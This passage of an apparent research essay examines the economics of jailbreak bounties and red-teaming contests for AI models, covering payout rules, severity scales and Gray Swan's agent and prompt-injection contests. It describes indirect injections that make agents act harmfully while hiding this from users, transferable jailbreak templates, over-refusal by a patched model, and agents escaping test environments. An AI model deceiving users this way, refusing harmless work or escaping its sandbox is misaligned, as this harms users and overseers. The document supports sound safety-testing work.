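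The rules also differ in how much they pay for each additional level. Under the linear rule, every level adds $1,500. Under the steep rule, the third level adds $285, the seventh $1,905 and the tenth $4,065. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the first nine levels add nothing and the tenth adds the full $15,000.

For the researcher who has cleared six levels, each further level would take 20 hours, which she values at $2,000, and she has a 75% chance of clearing it. She will give up the first time she fails. On average, continuing costs her about $5,500 and earns her about $3,100 under the linear rule, $4,700 under all-or-nothing and $5,500 under the steep rule. She roughly breaks even under the steep rule but should stop under the linear rule, even though it has already paid her the most.

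The comparison changes when the budget is fixed. A developer willing to spend $45,000 on these five results could raise the top reward to $25,000 under the steep rule or $45,000 under all-or-nothing. Carrying on would then earn the same researcher an average of about $9,200 or $14,200, respectively, both well above her costs. The all-or-nothing rule gives the strongest incentive to someone already close to finishing. But a developer setting the reward doesn't know how many people will finish, so it can't be sure of staying within its budget.

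A beginner faces the opposite situation. If the first two levels take her five hours each and her time is worth $100 an hour, she gains $2,000 after costs under the linear rule. Under the steep rule she loses $880 unless she can go further, and under all-or-nothing she loses $1,000. A linear reward is therefore better at attracting people who don't yet know whether they are good at jailbreaking.

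The payment rule also affects what the developer learns. Suppose a proper report takes five hours to write, and that time is worth $500. Under the linear rule, all five researchers would write one. Under the steep rule, four would, but the researcher who cleared two levels would not bother for $120. Under all-or-nothing, only the winner has a financial reason to report, so the developer might believe that its safeguard had one weakness when four other people had found ways through part of it.

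More reports are not always better, because someone has to check them and a researcher with a weak method can still collect money for the easiest questions. A fixed payment per question is also the same for easy and hard questions, and the difference in difficulty can be large. In Anthropic's programme, one question had four successful reports and another had more than 30. The developer could pay more for the hard questions, but it may not know which ones are hard until people have tried them.

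A steep payout curve seems to match the harm a jailbreak could do more closely when an attacker needs many correct answers in a row. Sharma and colleagues make a related point with a simple model of a multi-step scientific process. An attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps gets all ten only 0.6% of the time. With a 90% chance at each step, that rises to 35%. Improving a jailbreak that already works on most questions can therefore add much more danger than improving one that seldom works.

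This argument is weaker if the attacker already knows most of the process. An expert stuck on one step needs only one good answer, so a jailbreak that clears two levels could be enough. A developer with a steep payout curve would pay $120 for that jailbreak. The developer could keep the steep curve and add a separate award for a narrow jailbreak that gives an expert something hard to get elsewhere.

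Steep pay also encourages people to combine their work if the rules allow teams and the use of more than one jailbreak. Two researchers who have each cleared a different five levels would earn $1,875 apiece on their own but could share $15,000 as a team. Under the linear rule, they would receive $7,500 each either way. The developer would learn from the team's work what an attacker could do with several methods, but would not get a universal jailbreak.

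### Paying by severity

Counting questions works when a developer knows in advance what it wants to keep secret. That is harder to know in cybersecurity, where a criminal and someone protecting a network can make the same request. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) announced that the company was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners to develop a shared way to rate jailbreaks. Through Project Glasswing, selected organisations use Anthropic's models for cyber defence. Also on 30 June, Anthropic launched a HackerOne programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

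Anthropic's jailbreak reporting channel, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave discuss, is unpaid, although El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on a Spanish security blog, called it a bug bounty. Anthropic invites researchers to submit jailbreaks for review but has not attached a payment to any severity level. No results from the channel appear to be public.

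Severity instead affects how quickly the company responds. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, such as one that someone is using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

In the July draft of the CJS scale, Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. IT Brief New Zealand gives examples from both ends. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour for many kinds of attack gets CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a way of attacking databases, gets CJS-0 because anyone can find it in a tutorial.

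A second scale was available by November 2026 from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the forum wants a common way to measure attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards and to help developers see which weaknesses need attention. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* notes that the scale strongly resembles Anthropic's draft but finds no confirmation that one led to the other. The forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then.

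The forum's scale covers much the same four things as Anthropic's draft and gives zero to three points for each. A jailbreak earns three points for added ability if it leaves the model about as capable in an attack as it would be without safeguards, and three for range of tasks if it works without redesign on at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack. The total gives a rating from low to critical, though the score for added ability limits how far the other scores can move it.

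Both scales are meant for deciding what to fix first, and using them to set rewards would create odd incentives. Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak gets the maximum score for discoverability if it is already public, and zero if it took months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. That makes sense as a measure of immediate danger. But if pay rose with the score, a researcher could earn more by publishing her method before reporting it, and could earn less for a method that was hard to find.

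The forum's scale could cause a similar problem. A jailbreak scores zero for ease of discovery if it requires special access, such as a privileged account for a security researcher. Many bounty participants have such access. If their reward depended on the rating, they would need to show that the method also worked for ordinary customers, which might mean attacking the public product without permission.

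A developer could avoid both problems by ignoring ease of discovery when setting the payment. It could use the full rating to decide how urgently to respond, and base payment only on what the jailbreak makes possible and how little skill it takes to use. A separate rule could require confidentiality until the developer has had time to respond.

The steepness of the scale also matters. Suppose a developer paid $1,000 for CJS-1 and tripled the reward at each level, up to $27,000 for CJS-4. A researcher would then earn $18,000 more for a finding graded CJS-4 rather than CJS-3, and the developer, which also does the grading, would pay the difference. Outside graders would be more valuable here than in a programme with small differences in reward between levels.

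Payments would also change as other models improved. Both scales measure a jailbreak against what attackers can already do, so a method worth $9,000 one month could be worth nothing the next because a competitor had released a stronger model. This would give researchers a good reason to report quickly, but it would also expose them to a risk they can't control, unless the developer fixed the comparison at the date of the report.

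The Amazon report that led to Fable 5's suspension in June shows how far severity can differ from usefulness. Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If those tests are right, the jailbreak added almost no ability and would probably rate CJS-0.

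Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reported that the change also made Fable 5 refuse more harmless programming requests, although users had already complained that it was too restrictive. If rewards depended only on severity, an independent researcher who reported the same technique would probably have earned nothing. A fixed minimum payment for any report that leads the developer to change its safeguards would give her a reason to report it.

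## Prize pools and leaderboards

A prize pool costs the sponsor the same no matter how many attacks succeed. Suppose a sponsor shares $40,000 equally among all successful attacks. Each one earns $5 if participants find 8,000, but about $667 if the safeguards hold fairly well and participants find only 60.

A developer that pays a fixed sum for every distinct jailbreak can't know in advance how much it will spend in total. A prize pool sets the total, and because it is divided according to results, each finding earns more when there are fewer of them. With an ordinary bounty, the developer has to notice that nobody is winning and raise the reward.

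Entrants bear the uncertainty instead. If everyone else doubles their output and one participant doesn't, her pay falls by almost half, even though her work is as good as before. She also can't work out what she has earned until the contest ends.

Much of the public evidence comes from Gray Swan, an AI security company that runs contests on an online platform called the Arena. Gray Swan reports that its first contest, in September and October 2024, had 631 participants, 25 models and $40,000 in prizes. Participants aimed to jailbreak as many models as possible, as quickly as possible (Dziemian, *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024*). Later contests still rewarded quantity and speed but added other ways to earn money.

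### The agent challenge of 2025

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan ran a contest against AI agents built on 22 models. AISI was the main sponsor, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers contributed. Each participant faced a simulated agent with tools and a set of rules, and had to make it break a particular rule. In one scenario, the agent was a medical clerk, and participants had to make it reveal another patient's records. Gray Swan released 44 of these target behaviours in four waves, so that latecomers would still find something new to attack.

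Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* had a $171,800 prize pool. Gray Swan called each success a "break" and counted it once for each participant, model and behaviour, so finding a second way to make the same model leak the same records added nothing to a participant's score.

| Part of the pool | Amount | How participants earned it |
|---|---:|---|
| Leaderboards | $86,000 | Ranking by number of breaks in each of the first three waves and overall, with ties decided by speed |
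| Equal pay per break | $45,000 | A share of $15,000 for waves 1 and 2 together, and of $15,000 for each of waves 3 and 4 |
| First-break bonuses | $25,800 | $300 for the first person to break every behaviour in a wave on a given model |
| Over-refusals | $10,000 | $500 for each of the 20 people who found the most harmless requests that agents refused |
| Newcomers | $5,000 | $100 for each of the first 50 new users to score a break |

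Only the first 15,000 breaks counted towards the equal shares, so each one was worth at least $1. Participants had to earn $100 in total before Gray Swan paid them, and smaller sums carried over to future contests.

The over-refusal prize is unusual because the sponsors paid outsiders to find where agents already refused too much. The judging also differed from a developer's own bounty. Automated judges gave instant verdicts, experts from the British and American government institutes helped calibrate the judges, and participants who disagreed could appeal to a human, much as Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose for jailbreak reports.

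*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts and scored more than 62,000 breaks. Participants broke every model on every behaviour they tested. Gray Swan (2025) reports success rates per chat from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 6.49% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Zou and colleagues counted by user session instead and found an average of 12.7%. Direct requests succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, compared with 27.1% for indirect prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the agent reads.

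The prize pool averaged $2.77 per break. Gray Swan paid 161 people, about 8% of participants. The ten highest-ranked participants together received about $53,700, or 31% of the money. The winner of the overall leaderboard earned $7,332 in total, less than the $9,262 earned by the person in fourth place, because the prize for first place overall was only $2,000. By comparison, Anthropic paid $20,000 for the one universal jailbreak in its public challenge a month earlier.

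The sponsors also got reusable attacks. Zou and colleagues tried successful attacks on other models, and those that had beaten a robust model usually worked on weaker ones too. Models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives a transfer rate of 15% to 50%, depending on the model. One template, which needed only a new task inserted, worked for 58% of behaviours on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

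The researchers kept 4,700 of the best attacks as a standing test. Within 10 to 100 tries per behaviour, those attacks made most models, including two that had not been in the contest, break nearly all the rules. A bounty that rewarded only the first finder would have paid for just one method.

### Contests on hidden instructions

Gray Swan followed this with a three-week contest on indirect prompt injection, with $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe it in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*. Participants planted text in a simulated email, web page or code file. An attempt usually counted as a success only if the agent took a harmful action and its final reply to the user showed no sign of it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5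 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In both contests the prize pool came to about $86 per participant, but participants' effort was very uneven. In the injection contest, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of both the attempts and the successes, and several hundred others accounted for the rest.

On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan opened a larger contest on the same problem, with $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the AI developer Reflection AI. Gray Swan's *Latest News* (2026) calls this the largest prize pool yet. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that new scenarios were due each week until 2 November. No results appear to be public yet. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people now have the skill and the will to attack leading models, which may help explain the larger sum.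 The company also runs private arenas for vetted participants.

The rules on automation have changed since 2025, when participants had to write every attack by hand. In the new contest, a human must drive each AI agent under test, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't. The rule seems to be mainly a safety measure, since the company also watches for agents breaking out of its simulated environments. It may also help the scoring, because if participants could leave agents running unattended, a contest that pays by the number of successes might mostly reward whoever could afford the most computing.

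### One large prize or several

Francis Galton asked in 1902 how best to divide £100 between the first and second prizes in a competition. He suggested a ratio of three to one but did not specify the organiser's goal. *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2001) assumes that the organiser wants to maximise the contestants' total effort.

In their model, each contestant knows her own ability but only the general spread of everyone else's. All choose their effort at the same time. Whoever puts in the most wins the first prize, the next wins the second, and everyone bears the cost of her own effort whether she wins or not. That cost is

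cost = c × g(effort)

where c is lower for abler people and g is the same for everyone. If g is linear, the fortieth hour of work costs as much as the first. If g is convex, each further hour costs more than the one before, as it would for someone who starts with free evenings and then has to turn down paid work.

The organiser should put the whole pool into one prize if contestants' effort costs are linear or concave, meaning each further hour is no more burdensome than the last. If costs are convex, so that each further hour is more burdensome, several prizes may be better. Moldovanu and Sela explain that a second prize encourages contestants of middling or low ability, who have a better chance of coming second than first, but reduces the effort of the most able, who can now miss the first prize and still win something. With convex costs, the most able are already working at the point where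 extra effort is especially burdensome, so the organiser may lose less effort from them than it gains from the rest.

Suppose three contestants compete for $100,000, and each one's c is equally likely to fall anywhere between a minimum and twice that minimum. If cost rises linearly with effort, the model predicts that a single prize draws about 18% more total effort than two prizes of $50,000. If cost rises with the square of effort, the two prizes draw about 4% more, although a contestant of the highest possible ability would still work about 1.6 times as hard for the single prize as for the two smaller ones.

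The right way to divide a prize pool depends on what the sponsor wants. Yoon (2014), in *On the Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, treats maximizing total effort and maximizing the greatest single effort as separate goals. A developer that wants thousands of varied attacks for a test set cares about total effort. If the developer instead wants to know whether anybody can find a universal jailbreak, the best contestant's effort matters more, which is a reason to offer a large first prize.

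Luck and public leaderboards both weaken the case for a single prize in jailbreak contests. A participant may stumble on an idea that breaks many targets at once. Drugov and Ryvkin (2018), in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, find that splitting the prize money is better for raising total effort when luck is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme luck is fairly common. In Moldovanu and Sela's model, contestants can't see how their rivals are doing, but a participant who is 300 breaks behind on a public leaderboard can see that the first prize is out of reach. Prizes for lower ranks give her a reason to carry on.

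The number of entrants also matters. In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) studied 9,661 software contests and found that, as in the race model, each competitor tried less hard when there were more of them. But more competitors also made an exceptional solution more likely. The loss of effort mattered more on routine problems, and the greater chance of an exceptional solution mattered more when nobody knew in advance which approach would work.

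Attacking a weak model with published tricks is close to routine, but attacking a strong one is much less predictable. One of the top five in the 2025 challenge told Croft, in *Agent Red-Teaming*, that he spent several hours on one behaviour of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a method that had worked on every other model, then succeeded in ten minutes with a different idea. A contest open to anyone makes sense for strong models, provided the extra entrants really try, because a few hundred more registrations add little if 50 people make most of the attempts.

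### A $100,000 pool divided three ways

In a hypothetical contest with 100 entrants, one expert scores 900 breaks, nine skilled participants score 500 each, and ninety casual ones score 40 each, for a total of 9,000. The sponsor could give the whole prize pool to the winner, pay $28,000 for first place and $8,000 for each of the next nine places, or pay the same amount for every break.

| Participant | Winner takes all | Ten ranked prizes | Equal pay per break |
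|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Expert, 900 breaks | $100,000 | $28,000 | $10,000 |
| Each skilled participant, 500 breaks | $0 | $8,000 | $5,556 |
| Each casual participant, 40 breaks | $0 | $0 | $444 |

If a casual participant spends four hours finding her 40 breaks and values her time at $100 an hour, equal pay per break pays her about what her time is worth. The other two rules give her no financial reason to enter.

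Suppose another ninety casual participants join and also find 40 breaks each. Under equal pay, the value of a break falls from $11.11 to $7.94. The expert's earnings drop to about $7,100 and each skilled participant's to about $4,000. The sponsor gets 40% more breaks for the same money, but every existing participant earns less. Ranked prizes protect the existing top ten from this loss, because 40 breaks are too few to displace them.

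A live leaderboard can give the leader a reason to stop early. If the expert can see that her closest rivals are stuck on 500 breaks, she needs only 501 to win the single prize or the $28,000, and her last 399 earn her nothing. Under equal pay, those 399 breaks bring in about $4,200, so she has a reason to continue even when she is far ahead. A sponsor using ranked prizes could hide the standings to keep the leader working, but it would lose some of the publicity that makes people want to lead.

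In 2025 Gray Swan put half its pool into rankings and about a quarter into equal payments for each break. The ranking prizes were also fairly flat, with $45,000 split among the top 100 in the overall ranking. That suited a contest meant to collect a large set of attacks. A $2,000 first prize looks small for a sponsor hoping that one very able person would spend a month on the hardest model, even with the fast-tracked job interviews that Gray Swan and AISI offered the top ten.

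### What the scoring rules reward

Scoring participants by their number of successful breaks rewards them for attacking weaker models. In the 2025 challenge, participants needed about 15 chats for each break of Llama 3.3 70B and about 68 for each break of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. If every break counts the same, an hour on Llama earns over four times as much as an hour on Claude, and participants who can score repeat breaks have no reason to switch from Llama.

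Gray Swan counted each behaviour only once per model, so a participant who had broken Llama on all 44 behaviours had to attack other models to improve her score. Participants do seem to have shifted their effort. They had almost 119,000 chats with the standard version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more than with any other model, and 76,000 with Llama. Part of that difference arises because harder models take more tries to break, but participants kept trying when they could have given up.

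Breaking a hard model can also pay indirectly, because the same attack may work on other models. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from the injection contest, the 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. An attack that beats the hardest model could therefore give its finder roughly five to ten more breaks across the other twelve models. But participants could identify the hardest model only through failed attacks, because Gray Swan gave the models random names that differed from person to person.

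The count is a poor measure of how many separate weaknesses the participants found. Dziemian and colleagues identified 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one person, that worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. These attacks count as 63 successes on the scoreboard. A developer might block them all with one fix, or might learn more from this method than from 63 unrelated tricks, since it is the closest thing in the contest to a universal jailbreak. A sponsor could group similar attacks after the contest, as the researchers did, and add a prize for the method that works across the most scenarios and models.

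A break can also count after working only once. Participants in the injection contest could try an attack, look at the agent's response and submit the attack for judging only if it seemed to have worked. An attack that works one time in twenty has a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 tries. Some successful attacks later failed when the researchers reran them on the same model. OpenAI's requirement that a prompt injection work at least half the time would screen out many such attacks, but would require more testing for every submission.

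Speed decided the order at the top of the 2025 leaderboard. Five people tied on 924 breaks, which is exactly 44 behaviours times 21 models, so they had probably broken every available behaviour on every model except one late addition. The fastest received $2,000 and the slowest $1,000, but their ranking no longer showed who was the most capable attacker. Wyatt Walls, who came second, called the contest "a race" in remarks that Croft reprints, and said his prompts were not best practice but were good enough. Participants under that pressure will use methods they already know. Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* instead promised to reward creativity and persistence, which take longer to judge, in a small contest at a hacker conference.

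The $300 first-break bonus was meant to encourage complete coverage. To win it, a participant had to break every behaviour in a wave on one model, so she couldn't skip the hardest. But the bonus was the same for every model, which could make an easy model the better target. If twenty equally quick people can finish an easy model in one hour, while only three can finish a hard one and need ten hours, the expected bonus is $15 an hour on the easy model and $10 on the hard one. In this example, having fewer rivals on the hard model only partly makes up for the extra time.

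The obvious correction is to offer larger rewards for harder targets. Microsoft gave more points for harder levels in its Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge. But it is difficult to know before the contest which targets are hard. A sponsor could avoid this problem by setting aside an equal sum for each combination of model and behaviour and dividing it among everyone who breaks that combination. With $100,000 and 924 combinations, the sum for each would be about $108. If 100 people broke one, they would get about $1 each, but if only two did, they would get $54 each. Participants would then have a reason to look for what others had missed, and an even stronger reason to keep their methods secret until the end.

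Factors other than payment also steer participants. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) rewrote five sets of instructions from real exercises, including ones from Gray Swan and AISI, to vary the harm they named and how precisely they named it. They gave the rewritten instructions to an AI attacker and ran 22,500 attacks on five models. Instructions that contained examples were associated with higher success rates, while explicit definitions of the harm were associated with lower ones. Very general and very specific descriptions of the target had higher success rates than descriptions in between.

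The attackers in that experiment were unpaid language models, so it can't show how people respond to money. It does suggest caution when comparing success rates between contests with different instructions. A list of targets also limits what a contest can find, because participants earn nothing for reporting a dangerous failure outside the list. Gray Swan could test the effect of payment directly by randomly assigning participants to different scoring rules within one contest, much as it already assigns them different names for the same models.

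## Invitation-only programmes and the cost of taking part

Anyone can register for Gray Swan's public contests, but OpenAI and Anthropic choose who may compete for their biology bounties.

One reason programmes are invitation-only is that the material is dangerous. A winner ends up with detailed answers about biological threats, and even an unsuccessful participant sees the questions, which show what the developer most wants to keep secret. Some rounds have also tested safeguards before their release, so an attacker who got in could have started looking for ways around them early.

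In HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2024), Anthropic said it was starting with invitations so that it could refine its processes and respond to submissions quickly. It planned to open the programme more broadly later, but its biology bounty still required an application in 2026.

Participants also need permission to attack the model, because someone who spends weeks asking a chatbot about pathogens looks like an attacker, and the developer may ban her account. Anthropic therefore authorises participants to attack a separate copy of its model, although it doesn't expressly promise in its public terms never to ban them. A real attacker would also value permission to keep trying, so the developer has good reason to check who is asking for it.

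### Getting in

Anthropic (2025) opened its May 2025 round to researchers from the previous year's programme and to new applicants with experience in red teaming or jailbreaking. Participants tested an updated, unreleased version of Anthropic's classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet for rewards of up to $25,000. The round ended on 18 May, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new invitation-only bounty on Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats found on social media or public forums.

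Under the current rules, a successful applicant receives an invitation through HackerOne and opens a Claude developer account with a HackerOne email alias, which presumably helps Anthropic tell her attacks from ordinary traffic. She may tell people that the programme exists and that she belongs to it, but she needs permission to reveal her jailbreaks, the questions, details of the classifiers or models, or the names of other participants. Anthropic may use and publish her submissions indefinitely, with no further obligation to her.

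OpenAI asks applicants for less at the start. For its *Bio bug bounty* (2025), they gave their name, affiliation and a brief track record. OpenAI also invited people from "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers". By the GPT-5.5 round it was admitting people in cohorts, so someone who missed the first cohort could join a later one without reapplying. The NDA for that round covered every prompt, answer, finding and message. The continuing programme accepts applications at any time from people who already have a ChatGPT account.

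Gray Swan requires vetting and an NDA for its private arenas. According to Kahn, these sometimes contain models without guardrails, while the public arena contains only guarded ones. An unguarded model may answer a dangerous question without any jailbreak, so opening such an arena to everyone would expose the information that safeguards are meant to withhold.

Gray Swan recruits for its private engagements from the top performers in its public arena, "based on demonstrated results, not resumes", according to its marketing page, *The Red Team Your AI Hasn't Faced Yet*. Its secrecy rule for public practice events is much less strict than Anthropic's. Participants in its *Proving Ground* must keep their jailbreaks private until 30 days after an event ends.

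### How the terms change expected pay

In the inequality p × R + B > h × w + C, secrecy mainly reduces B, the benefits other than money. The researcher in the earlier example needed about a 21% chance of winning $35,000 to justify 80 hours of work. If an NDA removes her $1,000 in other benefits, she needs about a 24% chance. The loss is larger for someone who could turn a successful jailbreak into a published paper. If that paper would be worth $10,000 to their career, secrecy cuts the value of winning from $45,000 to $35,000.

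Read literally, Anthropic's terms also prevent the researcher from warning another developer whose model has the same weakness unless Anthropic agrees, which removes a benefit to both her and the public.

Vetting adds to C and makes entry uncertain. Suppose an application takes a researcher an hour, which she values at $100, and taking part would leave her $1,000 better off on average. She should apply only if she has more than a 10% chance of acceptance. A professional red teamer may feel sure of that, while a self-taught researcher with no affiliation may not bother. Vetting can therefore deter capable people from applying at all.

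Inviting fewer people raises each participant's chance of being paid (p). The increase is larger when only the first finder is paid than in Anthropic's programme, which pays for each novel jailbreak. In the earlier example of a $50,000 reward, cutting the field from 58 entrants to ten doubles each one's expected pay but lowers, from 87% to 30%, the chance that anyone finds a jailbreak. To keep that chance at 87%, the developer would need ten people who each had about a 19% chance of success, compared with 3.5% for the original entrants.

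### Machine-written reports

Software bounties can attract mostly invalid reports when submitting one costs almost nothing. One example is curl, a free tool for transferring data, which its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *The pressure* (2026) has perhaps thirty billion installations. The project opened its bounty on HackerOne in April 2019 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. For years, over 15% of submissions were genuine, but the figure fell below 5% in 2025 as the project received a flood of reports written with AI.

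Each false report could still take a long time to disprove. According to LWN, Stenberg tried asking reporters to declare their use of AI, but they soon stopped admitting to it. Bans didn't work well either, because a banned reporter could open a new account the next day. The project ended its bounty on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive for made-up reports. It also left HackerOne, but returned on 1 March without rewards, as Stenberg explained in *curl security moves again* (2026).

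The false reports largely stopped, but the number of submissions did not stay low. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that curl was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, that nearly all were written with AI, and that 15% to 16% identified genuine vulnerabilities. By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, and Stenberg was spending almost all his time on them.

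AI tools were also getting better around the time the bounty ended, which may explain some of the improvement in quality. People from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they had seen the same trend. Money alone does not explain the original flood of reports either. According to HackerOne's figures, reports to other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had stayed flat or declined slightly while curl's rose sharply.

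Submissions to the bounty platform HackerOne rose 76% in the year to March 2026, while the valid share held steady at 25% (Financial Times, 2026), so valid reports must have risen by about as much. Bugcrowd (2026), another platform, reported that its queues grew by more than 334% in three weeks and blamed low-quality reports. Some came from novices and automated systems, and others from security firms that were apparently submitting weak reports from several accounts and using Bugcrowd's verdicts to train their own AI.

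Bugcrowd began to ban accounts that submitted reports in bulk and to require proof of identity after ten invalid reports. In May, Bugcrowd (2026) extended identity checks to everyone who submits to its managed bounties and limited how many reports a poor performer could have under review at once. Oyama and colleagues list similar rules elsewhere. Immunefi, a platform for cryptocurrency projects, limits newcomers to one report a day until they earn a payment. The Node.js software project blocks people with no track record on HackerOne.

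Other programmes ask researchers for money to submit a report. At Cantina, another bounty platform, some bounties require a deposit, which the platform refunds for valid reports and honest mistakes but keeps for low-effort or AI-generated ones. A false report with a 1% chance of earning $5,000 has an expected value of $50 if submission is free. If the sender will almost certainly forfeit a $100 deposit, she instead expects to lose about $50. A careful researcher with a 2% risk of losing the same deposit by mistake has an expected cost of only $2, as long as she has $100 to spare. The blockchain project Ethereum instead requires a non-refundable payment, so honest and careless reporters pay the same amount. Stenberg decided against charging because international payments and refunds would create work and fees would deter some people with real findings.

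Proof requirements can also exclude genuine reports. GitHub's *Raising the bar* urges researchers to prepare a working demonstration before submitting, which is usually a sensible way to catch unfounded claims. But Oyama and colleagues describe how the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys and received no bounty, because the reviewers wanted proof that the company could only have obtained by breaking into a system.

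### When barriers help the vendor

Oyama and colleagues add these barriers to their model of the race between researchers and attackers. Each researcher bears a participation cost C, which could represent the time needed for a proof, a deposit or an identity check. As before, researchers join until their expected payoff just covers this cost. Attackers don't bear it because they never use the platform.

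The vendor pays to handle reports as well as paying bounties and suffering attacks. The model assumes that the number of reports rises in proportion to the researchers' total effort:

vendor's cost = expected damage + expected bounties + β × number of researchers × effort of each

Here β is the cost of handling the reports that one unit of effort produces. In the main example, a 36% increase in the entry cost C reduces the number of researchers from about 26 to nine. Each remaining researcher puts in about 17% more effort, because the prize must cover a higher entry cost and fewer people compete for it. Total effort still falls by 60%, so attackers win more of the races and expected damage rises.

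| Handling cost β | Vendor's cost before | Vendor's cost after | Change |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 13.10 | 14.28 | +1.18 |
| 0.20 | 14.95 | 15.01 | +0.06 |
| 0.40 | 16.80 | 15.75 | −1.05 |

When reports cost nothing to handle, the barrier leaves the vendor 1.18 units worse off, even after savings on bounties. But the barrier also reduces total effort by about 5.57 units, and each unit of reduced effort saves the vendor β in handling costs. The barrier therefore breaks even at β = 1.18 / 5.57, or about 0.211, and helps the vendor only when β is higher.

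The threshold of 0.211 is in the model's own units, so a developer can't compare it with its cost per report in dollars. It is more informative to see how the threshold changes with the vendor's loss from a successful attack. If an attack costs the vendor 10 units instead of 30, the threshold falls to 0.118. If it costs 100, the threshold rises to 0.849, although the higher barrier then drives away every researcher. Barriers are therefore most likely to harm the vendors that would lose the most from a successful attack.

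A platform might not notice the harm, because its researchers' success rates improve even as attackers find flaws first more often. In the main example, each remaining researcher's chance of being the first to find a flaw rises from 1.7% to 2.3%.

The threshold result also depends on a fixed bounty, which the vendor sets without considering the cost of handling reports and leaves unchanged when the barrier goes up. If the vendor can adjust the bounty, the barrier never helps in the main example, because the vendor can reduce the number of reports by offering less money. Oyama and colleagues find an exception when researchers would take part even for no reward. Curl seems to have been in that position in 2026, when reports kept coming after it had cut its bounty to zero.

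The model's main weakness is that it contains no worthless reports. It assumes that every report results from real searching and costs the same to handle, so it leaves out the benefit platforms most wanted from their rules, which was fewer worthless reports. Oyama and colleagues conclude that a filter for bad reports would be better than a general barrier to taking part, provided the filter rarely rejected good ones.

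Some of this applies to jailbreaks. A person who wants to misuse ChatGPT doesn't apply to OpenAI's bounty or sign its NDA, so here too those burdens fall only on researchers. But an attacker can use a jailbreak without stopping researchers from finding and reporting it, so losing researchers does harm mainly by delaying the fix. The model may overstate or understate that harm.

AI developers also set their entry rules and rewards together, which makes them more like the vendor that adjusts its bounty. A biology jailbreak is expensive to grade because an expert may have to read it, which is a reason to have a barrier to entry, but the potential harm is also very large, which is a reason not to. Nobody appears to have measured both the grading cost and the potential harm for a jailbreak programme. Since much of the harm would fall on the public, a developer that considers only its own costs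 is likely to restrict entry too much.

In the model, all researchers are equally able and leave by choice. A developer that vets applicants would lose less than the model predicts if it keeps out mostly weak ones, but could lose more if it turns away people with unusual talent.

### Open or closed

The best argument for openness is that skilled jailbreakers can come from unexpected backgrounds. In a Hacker News discussion of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty, one anonymous commenter doubted that the best people for the task would be on a vetted list. Gray Swan's experience supports that doubt. Kahn reports that the top performer in the company's original arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan's chief executive, Fredrikson, believes an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience.

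OpenAI and Anthropic accept applications from people they don't know. Fredrikson says that attacking agents now takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did. Still, an application form that asks for affiliation and experience favours people who have them. An open qualifying contest would be fairer. A developer could have its classifiers guard harmless invented facts, let anyone try to get past the classifiers, and invite the best participants to work on the dangerous questions.

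The dangerous answers a jailbreak can produce are a strong reason to restrict access to unguarded models and to accounts allowed to attack without limit. They are a much weaker reason to restrict bounties on a product already on sale, since attackers can use it without joining a bounty. Anthropic included questions about chemical weapons in its public challenge in 2025. A developer could keep its question set private and still pay outsiders who break the public product, although it would have to tell them how to test their method without risking a ban.

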